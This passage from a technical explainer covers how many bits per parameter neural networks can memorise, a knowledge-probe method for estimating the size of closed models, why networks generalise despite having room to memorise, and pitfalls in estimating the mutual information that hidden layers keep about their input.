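| 6,240 | 14.33 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.00 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The logarithm arises because each parameter holds a roughly constant number of bits. Each new entity adds d numbers to the table and three facts to store, each of log₂ n bits. If each number can hold only about two bits, d has to grow in proportion to log n.

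Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. The model needed a width of 6 with 9,216 entities and one relation, but 45 with 96 entities and 96 relations, so the number of facts does not determine the width by itself. Counting all parameters, the two models store about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, although one model's table is 48 times as long as the other's.

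Adding layers gives a similar result. At a width of 8, a model with one layer could memorise 730 facts and a model with 16 layers could memorise 4,850. The increase is far less than 16-fold, but the total number of parameters, including the larger table, grew only about ninefold. The ratio was about 2.0 bits per parameter with one layer and 1.9 with 16, which is compatible with capacity growing linearly with the number of parameters.

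### What moves the estimate

Other experiments have produced lower figures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also found that capacity was proportional to the number of parameters, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates 0.785 bits per parameter, using random labels.

| Study | Data | Training | Criterion | Bits per parameter |
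|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 1 million steps | Bits saved | 3.5 (bfloat16), 3.8 (float32) |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random tokens | 256,000 steps | Bits saved | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | Bits saved on facts | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 exposures | Bits saved on facts | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Up to 40,000 exposures | 100% recall | 2.0 to 2.2 on the larger datasets |
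| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 80,000 or 200,000 steps | 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

Tan and colleagues measured more storage with longer training: 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. With a fixed number of steps, a larger dataset means fewer exposures per example. In Morris and colleagues' runs, the model saw each sequence only 256 times when the dataset held 8 million sequences. Their models stored fewer bits on the largest datasets than at the plateau, and the researchers expected the number to rise with more training.

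The number of exposures needed also depends on the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorised a sequence after fewer exposures. When the team replaced all the training sequences with new random ones, accuracy fell to chance but then recovered faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer model learnt some of the new sequences from a single exposure. Training on random data can teach a network to memorise more efficiently, even though the data contain no patterns that would help it predict new sequences.

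Basareh and colleagues repeated their width experiment but tuned only the learning rate and batch size. The number of parameters in the transformer layer then grew roughly as N^1.5 instead of (log N)². The limited search also hid the effect of structure in the data. In one dataset, every relation was symmetric, so half of the facts followed from the other half. Fully tuned transformers needed less width for this dataset than for random facts, but with limited tuning they needed the same width for both.

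**Precision.** Morris and colleagues found that increasing the bits per weight from 16 to 32 raised average capacity by only 9%. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained models' weights to 8 bits lost almost none of the stored facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

**Architecture.** With 1,000 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li measured about two bits per parameter even in transformers without feed-forward layers, the layers that process each token separately. With 100 exposures, removing these layers cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Basareh and colleagues found that OLMo-3, a newer design, could memorise 6,240 facts at a width of 6, whereas GPT-2 needed a width of about 14. OLMo-3 therefore stored at least 2.7 bits per parameter, compared with 2.1 for GPT-2. The OLMo-3 figure is a minimum because it counts separate embedding tables for input and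 output, which the model may not have.

Tan and colleagues also studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Adapters in the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters of about the same size in the attention layers stored 2.03.

One of their results shows how an unrelated bottleneck can make capacity look low. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen output layer was too weak to give any token a probability above about 2%, so the adapter could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits. After they added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

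Counting the bits saved gives credit for partial memories, unlike requiring perfect recall. Tan and colleagues trained a small adapter on datasets of three sizes, and it stored 98% of the content of 800 sequences, 93% of 1,600 and 54% of 3,200. The last result is the largest in absolute terms, equivalent to about 1,730 complete sequences. The adapter would have failed a test of perfect recall even on the 800 sequences.

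Nguyen and colleagues counted a 100-bit sequence as fully memorised if the model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly, and as not memorised otherwise. If the errors fall at random, predictions that are 90% accurate provide only about 53 bits of information about the sequence, but this method counts all 100. Predictions that are 89% accurate provide about 50 bits, but the method counts none. The total can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how many sequences fall on each side of the threshold.

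### Estimating the size of closed models

Many AI companies do not publish how many parameters their models have, but a limit on bits per parameter suggests a way for outsiders to estimate the number. If a model has stored F independent facts of b bits each and can store at most c bits per parameter, it must have at least Fb/c parameters.

Nobody can list every fact that a model knows, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a sample of 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Typical questions ask when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist works on, and a model cannot work out the answers by reasoning. Li tested 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The line fitted to these results gives an estimate of a closed model's size from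 its accuracy. Measurements of bits per parameter motivate the method, but the calculation does not use them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. An error of one percentage point in accuracy changes the estimate by about 16%. Only two of the open models had more than a trillion parameters, so estimates for the largest closed models are mostly extrapolation.

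The method assumes that open and closed models devote a similar share of their capacity to obscure facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge takes up much of a model's capacity, and that the capacity for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters. The training data can change this share. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Adding a special token at the start of each useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. Two models of the same size could therefore differ greatly in how many rare facts they store.

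The method also assumes that a model will give any answer it has stored. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refused to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. On the fitted line, this drop in score would make the newer model about 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. A model that looked up answers online would instead appear larger than it is.

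The results are also sensitive to the scoring. The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although Li wrote that it did not. Wrong answers carried a penalty, so scores could be negative. Small models guess wrongly more often, so this floor raised their scores and flattened the fitted line, which inflated the estimates for the most accurate models. Without the floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider reliable either.

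In reply, Li listed combinations of scoring rules and calibration models that gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper, which gives the estimate of 4.7 trillion, does not penalise wrong answers and excludes 89 flawed questions.

The premise that facts take up a fairly fixed amount of space is better supported. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no detectable improvement over time in accuracy at a given size. Sturb and LawrenceC had confirmed this result for the paper's first version under every variation they tried. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, which relies more on scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 percentage points per month at a given size.

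## Why room to memorise does not settle what is learnt

An experiment with random labels made the link between capacity and generalisation a central problem for the field. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random class and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

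| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

A random choice among ten classes carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits. The Inception network can hold them all by storing 0.1 bits per parameter. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, a low rate for the transformers in the previous section, it could store five times as many labels.

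The network therefore also had room to memorise the true labels without learning anything about the images, but it classified 86% of new images correctly. Its generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain this difference because they have the same value in both cases. The same is true of uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example changes, because its definition does not depend on how the labels relate to the images.

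*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why training is not limited to a small, simple class of the functions a network can represent. If it were, the generalisation gap would be small for any labels. Random labels force a high error on new data, so the training error would also have to be high, but networks trained on random labels reached a training error close to zero. Training may favour some functions over others, but it does not exclude the ones that memorise.

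Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, does not explain generalisation either. Adding random cropping and weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached about 90% training accuracy on random labels even with its regularisers on. One exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit the random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay.

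A network can also memorise wrong labels and still generalise from the correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

### Text, and what happens when capacity runs out

Morris and colleagues repeated their capacity experiments using web text, with duplicate sequences removed, instead of random tokens. They again measured memorisation as the bits saved relative to a reference model. One reference they used here was an "oracle", the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation data.

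For a model of a given size, memorisation rose with the size of the training set and then fell. The loss on new text began to improve only once the training set had filled the model's capacity, which took roughly 100,000 sequences, depending on the model. The measured fall depends partly on the reference models, because their training data included the smaller models' training text. A sequence memorised by both a smaller model and its reference model would not count towards the smaller model's memorisation.

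The same experiments showed double descent. In its usual form, test error falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. These experiments instead varied the ratio of dataset size to model capacity. Test loss rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each sequence separately has to share information between sequences, which leads to generalisation.

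However, they also found double descent on random strings, which have no shared patterns to learn. On such strings the test loss can only fall back towards that of a uniform guess, as the model makes fewer confident wrong predictions. So the second descent is not enough to show that a model has learnt something general.

Two other tests support the view that models memorise less about each sequence when the training set is larger. In membership inference, an outsider uses the model's loss on a sequence to guess whether it was in the training set. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.56 billion parameters has room for about 300 bits on each of 18.9 million sequences, but only 33 bits on each of 170.7 million. The guesses had an F1 score of 0.96 with the smaller training set and 0.55 with the larger one, where random guessing scores 0.5. In the other test, models received the first 32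 tokens of a sequence and had to complete it. Models with very small training sets could complete every training sequence. With large training sets, the success rate was almost the same for training text as for unseen text, so generalisation accounts for the successes.

### A race between memorising and generalising

The CIFAR-10 classifiers generalised even though they had room to memorise their training data, so a lack of room cannot be the only reason that networks generalise. Song and Ye examined this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* using modular division, a task that a network can learn either as a table of answers or as a rule. For a prime p, the network receives a and b and must output the number c for which c × b leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. Half of the p(p−1) possible questions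 formed the training set.

For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 questions. Song and Ye counted log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits per answer because their vocabulary has two extra symbols, so the answers take 43,300 bits. At their measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store the answers. The smallest networks that mastered the task were slightly below this size, so training can find a rule that takes up less space than the stored answers.

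On this task, networks sometimes fit the training data first and perform well on new questions only later, which researchers call grokking. If grokking began as soon as a network had room for the table, it would begin at about 55,000 parameters. Song and Ye found that networks well above their storage estimates could still generalise with no delay. Their explanation compares two times, both in epochs (passes through the training data):

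- **Generalisation time** is how long a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out questions.
- **Memorisation time** is how long a network of the same size takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels with the same number of bits.

Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the information in the dataset divided by the network's estimated capacity. For f between 0.018 and 0.513, the fitted law is

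T_mem ≈ 12.07 e^(11.1f)

At p = 113, a network with 110,000 parameters has twice the room it needs to memorise the table, so f = 0.5. The formula then gives a memorisation time of about 3,100 epochs, while Song and Ye's fitted law gives a generalisation time of about 240. The network would therefore learn the rule long before it could memorise the table, despite having room for all of it. In larger networks f is smaller, and memorisation speeds up more than generalisation does.

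Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the size at which the two measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began in all ten runs, although grokking typically began at a size 32% below the crossing. The crossing also predicted the onset better than the storage estimate alone did. Part of this agreement follows from the method, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same accuracy curve. The definition of grokking is also loose, since a delay of one epoch counts. At p = 113, a network with about 138,000 parameters qualified with a shortest delay of two epochs.

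Song and Ye then used their laws to predict that above some prime p, a network of any size should generalise before it memorises, because the table of answers grows roughly with the square of p, which slows memorisation. To estimate this critical prime, they fitted memorisation time separately on fuller networks, as 2.94 e^(15.5f), and obtained 167.9, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. In tests on larger primes, three network sizes at 173 and one each at 181 and 191 still grokked in all ten runs. No tested size grokked in all ten runs at 193, 197 or 199. When they cut the training set at p = 197 from half of the questions to 40%, consistent grokking returned, as the laws imply.

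The critical prime is only approximate. The two measured times still crossed at several primes above 168, where the fitted laws do not cross. At 197, networks of one size showed a delay in eight of ten runs.

### A bias towards simple functions

Comparing how long a network takes to generalise with how long it takes to memorise does not explain why it finds a function that generalises when a vast number of others also fit the training data. One proposed explanation is that most settings of the weights give simple functions.

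Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, although even one repeat would be extremely improbable if all functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89. The frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, which means their output strings contained a lot of repetition.

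This agrees with a general bound from algorithmic information theory. If K(f) is an approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, the probability that random weights produce f is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 20 has a probability of at most one in a million, and a function of complexity 100 at most one in 10^30. The bound requires that the rule that turns weights into functions is itself simple compared with the functions, and that many settings of the weights give the same function. It is only an upper limit. It does not prove that a network is biased, and it allows a simple function to be rare. The evidence for the bias is therefore the experiments.

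Those experiments could not vary the bias, so another property of the networks might have caused the good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing the size of the initial weights. In networks with the tanh activation function, larger initial weights weaken the bias without changing which functions the architecture can represent. The researchers trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a random choice among them does no better than chance. Networks with small initial weights predicted simple target functions much better than networks with large ones, but both did badly on very complex targets.

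The bias towards simple functions has to be strong because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), the functions at one level of complexity are together about 1,000 times more likely than those at a level 100 bits lower. In the network with large initial weights, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

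There are several objections to this account:

- **Training is not random sampling.** Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks almost uniformly among the weights that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues found that the functions reached by training and by sampling had similar probabilities in the seven-input system, but accept that training can add biases of its own.
- **Larger systems offer less direct evidence.** On the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights also led to worse generalisation, but these systems are too big for the full calculation.
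- **The account covers only the basic puzzle.** It addresses why large networks generalise at all. It does not explain why one good architecture outperforms another.
- **A simple function can be the wrong one.** *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features, which can work on held-out test data and then fail in deployment.

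### Parity: easy to represent, hard to learn

Some functions are simple to describe and easy to represent, but gradient descent fails to learn them. A parity function outputs +1 if the number of ones in a chosen subset of its d input bits is even, and −1 if it is odd. A network with one hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units can represent any parity of k bits exactly.

Identifying the subset takes few examples. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, solves the system quickly. With 30 input bits, 40 random examples determine the subset with a probability of about 99.9%. Parities are therefore PAC learnable, even with limited computing time.

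In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on randomly chosen parities of d input bits. Learning became harder as d increased, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

The explanation lies in the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces the loss fastest. Suppose that the target is a random member of a class H. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, at any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most G²/|H|, under three conditions:

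- The functions in H have a mean square of at most 1 and are uncorrelated with one another over the inputs. Parities meet this condition when the input bits are independent fair coin flips.
- The network's output is differentiable in its weights, and the mean squared length of its gradient is at most G².
- The loss is the squared error or, for labels of +1 and −1, a function of the output times the label whose slope never exceeds 1 in size.

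With 30 bits there are about a billion parities, so the variance is at most about a billionth of G². The gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the target, and this holds for every architecture that meets the conditions.

A tiny signal could still be enough if the gradients were exact. The proof that training fails therefore assumes that each gradient has an arbitrary error, which can be much smaller than a computer's rounding error. With this error, training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the error makes gradient descent a "statistical query" method, which receives only approximate averages over the data. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that any such method needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity.

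Kearns's result leaves open whether one particular parity, such as that of all d bits, is hard. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that every sufficiently large parity is hard in a specific setting. The network has one hidden layer of n ReLU units, and the inputs are uniformly random. The loss is minus the average product of output and label, so 0 is uninformative and −1 corresponds to an exact match. Training uses the exact gradient with step size η and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² at each step, and the initial weights have the same distribution as the noise. If d is at least 30 and the parity covers k bits, where

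k ≥ 72 max{ln(6ndσ), ln(5ndσ²(T+1))}

then after T steps the loss is within e^(−k/18) of zero, with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) e^(−k/18)

The constants are loose. For a run of 1,000 steps, this probability is positive only for parities of at least 125 bits, but the networks in the 2017 experiment failed at about 30 bits.

No result of this kind can cover every network, because a designer who knows the parity can build it into the network. Stochastic gradient descent can also learn any parity on some artificial networks with specially chosen initial weights, because the weight updates carry out Gaussian elimination. This depends on numerical precision. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) considers gradients with rounding error ρ, each averaged over a batch of b examples. If bρ is small enough, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable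 network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If bρ² is large enough, stochastic gradient descent can learn only what statistical-query algorithms can.

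## Estimating the information a hidden layer keeps about its input

The experiments so far measured what the weights store about the training data. The information that a hidden layer keeps about the current input, I(X;Z), is harder to measure because in most networks its true value is either infinite or a constant that training does not change.

### The true value is usually infinite or constant

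Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If X is a random number between 0 and 1 and a unit outputs Z = tanh(X), different inputs give different outputs, so Z determines X exactly. The first k binary digits of X carry k bits, and Z determines all of them however large k is, so I(X;Z) is infinite.

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the same holds in every hidden layer of a deterministic network, for almost every setting of the weights, under two conditions:

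- At least part of the input distribution is continuous, with a density that is itself continuous on some closed and bounded region.
- The activation function has a continuous and strictly positive slope, like tanh, or it stretches and shrinks differences only by limited factors, like the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of setting them to zero.

The width of the layer makes no difference, since a single real number can have unlimited digits. The main exceptions are activation functions with flat parts. A layer of k threshold units has at most 2^k activation patterns, so it holds at most k bits. A ReLU layer holds no information about the input if all its units always output zero, but it holds infinite information if any unit's output varies continuously with a continuous input.

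Experimenters usually have a finite dataset and treat its n distinct inputs as equally likely. Since the input X determines the layer's activations Z, I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z), which is log₂ n if no two inputs produce identical activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) note in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, with strictly increasing activation functions, distinct inputs share activations only for a negligible set of weights.

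With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true value of I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training, as long as no two inputs collide. Collisions reduce it to 6.5 bits in a layer with one ReLU unit that outputs zero for half of the inputs and a different positive number for each of the others. In a wide layer, two inputs collide only if every unit gives them the same output.

### How binning makes information seem to disappear

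In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained a small tanh network on 4,096 equally likely inputs and reported that its hidden layers lost information about the input late in training. To estimate this information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with the number of its bin, and calculated the entropy of the resulting patterns, H(bin(Z)).

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explained the fall with a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh. Suppose that the 4,096 inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In exact arithmetic, tanh keeps them all distinct, but the binned estimate depends on the weight:

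| Weight | True I(X;Z) | Estimate with 30 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 12 bits | 4.9 bits |
| 10 | 12 bits | 2.0 bits |
| 100 | 12 bits | 1.2 bits |

With a small weight, all the outputs lie near zero and share a few bins. A weight of 1 spreads them over all 30 bins. With a large weight, the unit saturates, meaning nearly all its outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins. The estimate then approaches 1 bit. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the estimate first rises and then falls.

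Saxe and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with bins that were narrower near −1 and 1, where a saturated unit's outputs lie. The fall in estimated information disappeared in most layers. When they binned at the computer's full numerical precision, the estimate for most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the last and smallest layers lost information, near the end of training, when some outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number.

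Binning can fail to detect clustering in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per unit in a network that classified 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A layer of 128 units then has 2^128 possible patterns, and almost every image had its own. The estimate therefore stayed close to its maximum of log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits throughout training, even though the layer's outputs for images of the same digit moved closer together.

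Binned estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's exact values, not the binned ones. Geiger cites a network in which a layer of 2 units feeds a layer of 12. The estimate was higher for the 12-unit layer throughout training, although that layer cannot hold more information about the input than the 2-unit layer. With 30 bins per unit, the 2-unit layer has only 900 possible patterns, which limits its estimate to 9.8 bits.

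Binning measures how spread out the representations are relative to the bin width. The estimate falls when points cluster or when the whole set of activations shrinks. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore recommend H(bin(Z)) as a measure of clustering that takes little compute, but not as an estimate of mutual information.

### Noise added only for the measurement

A kernel density estimate replaces the bins with imaginary noise. The experimenter assumes that the layer's activations include Gaussian noise of variance σ², though the network runs without it. Each of the n inputs then contributes a small cloud centred on its activations zᵢ, and the information is at most

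−(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (2σ²)) ]

Replacing σ² with 4σ² gives a lower bound. If 4,096 points all lie far apart compared with σ, each inner average is 1/4,096 and the estimate is 12 bits. If they form two tight clusters of equal size, far from each other, each inner average is 1/2 and the estimate is 1 bit. The formula depends only on the distances between points, so, like binning, it measures how the points are arranged in space.

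The choice of σ is arbitrary, and the result depends on the scale of the activations. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Dividing the first weight by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 leaves every prediction the same. But with a Gaussian input of variance 1, a first weight that starts at 1 and assumed noise of variance 0.1, the measured information in the hidden unit drops from 1.7 bits to 0.07.

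Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the entropy of Z from the distance between each point and its closest neighbours. The matrix-based method that Yu and colleagues describe builds a table of similarities between all pairs of points and computes an entropy from the table's eigenvalues. The user again has to choose a distance at which two points count as similar. For k tight clusters of equal size that are far apart, the entropy is log₂ k bits.

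### Noise that belongs to the network

If the network itself is noisy, I(X;Z) can be finite and change during training. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes this noise from noise or binning that is only part of the measurement.

Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to the output of every hidden unit. Later layers receive the noisy values, so the data processing inequality holds. On handwritten digits, the network made about 50 errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2,200 with β = 0.5.

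To estimate I(X;Z), they proceeded as follows:

1. Run many inputs through the network and record the layer's activations just before it adds its own noise. The distribution of Z is approximately a mixture of Gaussians centred on these points. Compute the mixture's entropy.
2. Run a single input through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers each time, and compute the entropy of the mixture that results. Repeat this for every input and take the average.
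3. Subtract the second entropy from the first.

*Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) explains that this works because the designer knows the noise distribution, so only the signal needs sampling. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. For a network whose hidden layers had 3 to 10 units, the theory required 4 billion samples to guarantee an average error of about 1 bit. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the results.

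The estimate reflects how many groups of inputs the noise leaves distinguishable, so the choice of β still matters. In one of their examples, a single tanh unit receives four equally likely inputs, three from one class and one from the other. With little noise, the unit can hold up to 2 bits. This falls to 0.8 bits if training moves the three inputs of one class so close together that the noise hides their differences. With more noise, those three are indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rises as the two classes separate.

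Standard dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. This does not make I(X;Z) finite for continuous inputs, because there is some chance that every activation survives unchanged. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each activation by a random number with a mean of 1, and Adilova and colleagues proved that the mutual information is then finite for a wide range of networks. Because this noise scales with the activations, rescaling them all does not change the mutual information, whereas it would with noise of a fixed size. Adilova and colleagues left dropout on for their measurements, but users normally turn it off after training, which makes the network deterministic. The measured values therefore describe only the noisy network.

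**Bounds built into training.** Some networks learn how much noise to add. For each input x, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution e(z|x), and the network draws Z from it. In the conditional entropy bottleneck, a method that Adilova and colleagues used, a second model q(z|y) learns to predict Z from the label y alone. The training loss includes the average KL divergence between the two, which satisfies

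E[D(e(z|x) ‖ q(z|y))] = I(X;Z|Y) + E[D(p(z|y) ‖ q(z|y))]

where p(z|y) is the true distribution of Z for that label. The last term cannot be negative, so the training loss provides an upper bound on I(X;Z|Y) at no extra cost. The bound is close only if q fits well. I(X;Z|Y) is the information about the input beyond what the label already gives, and it is lower than I(X;Z) by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, or 3.3 bits for ten classes. Because training penalises this quantity directly, the result does not show how much information an ordinary network would keep.

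### Neural estimators

For large layers, researchers often train a second neural network to estimate the mutual information. They still need noise, because if the true value is infinite, the estimate depends on the estimator's design and the size of the dataset.

**MINE** (mutual information neural estimation) trains a network f to give high scores to true pairs of x and z, and low scores to shuffled pairs, in which z comes from a different input. It relies on the inequality

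I(X;Z) ≥ E_true[f] − ln E_shuffled[e^f]

in nats, a unit equal to 1.44 bits. Very rare pairs can dominate the second average because of the exponential. If these pairs make up a fraction 1/N of all shuffled pairs, a sample of N will miss them at least a quarter of the time, and the estimate will be too high.

**CLUB** (contrastive log-ratio upper bound) trains a model to predict z from x and compares the log-probabilities it gives to true and shuffled pairs. The estimate is an upper bound on the mutual information if the model is accurate enough.

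**Difference of entropies** (DoE) fits one model to z alone and another to z given x. The estimate of mutual information is the first model's average code length minus the second's. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proposed this method in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* and tested it on 128 pairs of Gaussian variables, whose mutual information can be calculated exactly with a formula. They compared it with MINE and with contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a model to pick out the true partner from a batch of samples. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 samples.

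| True value (bits) | MINE | CPC | DoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

The CPC estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, here log₂ 128 = 7 bits. The test favoured all the methods, since McAllester and Stratos tuned each one's settings using the true value. The DoE model in the table was also Gaussian, like the data, although a model with a different distribution did about as well.

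Both code lengths in DoE are too long on average because no model is perfect, but the errors partly cancel. McAllester and Stratos therefore describe DoE as neither an upper nor a lower bound. Adilova and colleagues call it a lower bound, arguing that the second model has the harder task and so the larger error. This is plausible but not guaranteed. In the Gaussian test, one DoE estimate was 6.04 bits, above the true value of 5.96. Adilova and colleagues found that DoE converged best on the representations of an image classifier. CLUB gave similar results apart from two outliers, and MINE barely converged.

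### Why no guaranteed lower bound can be large

McAllester and Stratos proved that the difficulty is not specific to MINE. Consider any method that takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is at most the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the number it returns is no more than

2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

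With a million samples, a guaranteed lower bound on the information a layer holds about its input cannot exceed 47 bits. Guaranteeing 1,000 bits would take about 10^149 samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a related limit of log N for lower bounds on KL divergence, where N is the number of samples.

The proof uses the same calculation as the birthday paradox. Suppose a million samples of X are all different. They could come from a distribution with unlimited entropy, but also from one with only 10^14 equally likely values, which has an entropy of 46.5 bits. A million draws from the second distribution would contain no repeats 99.5% of the time. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of X, so no method can safely report more than about 46.5 bits from these samples. The paper that introduced MINE contained a proof that a much smaller sample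 would be enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in it.

The theorem covers only lower bounds that hold for every distribution, so it does not rule out accurate estimates of large values. An estimator can do better if it uses the known form of the noise or if, like DoE, it does not guarantee a lower bound.

### Checklist for a published estimate

1. **What is the source of the noise?** Something has to make the value finite and able to change, such as discrete activations, noise in the network, or noise or bins added by the experimenter. If the network is deterministic and its activations are continuous, a reported fall in I(X;Z) is normally an effect of the measurement.
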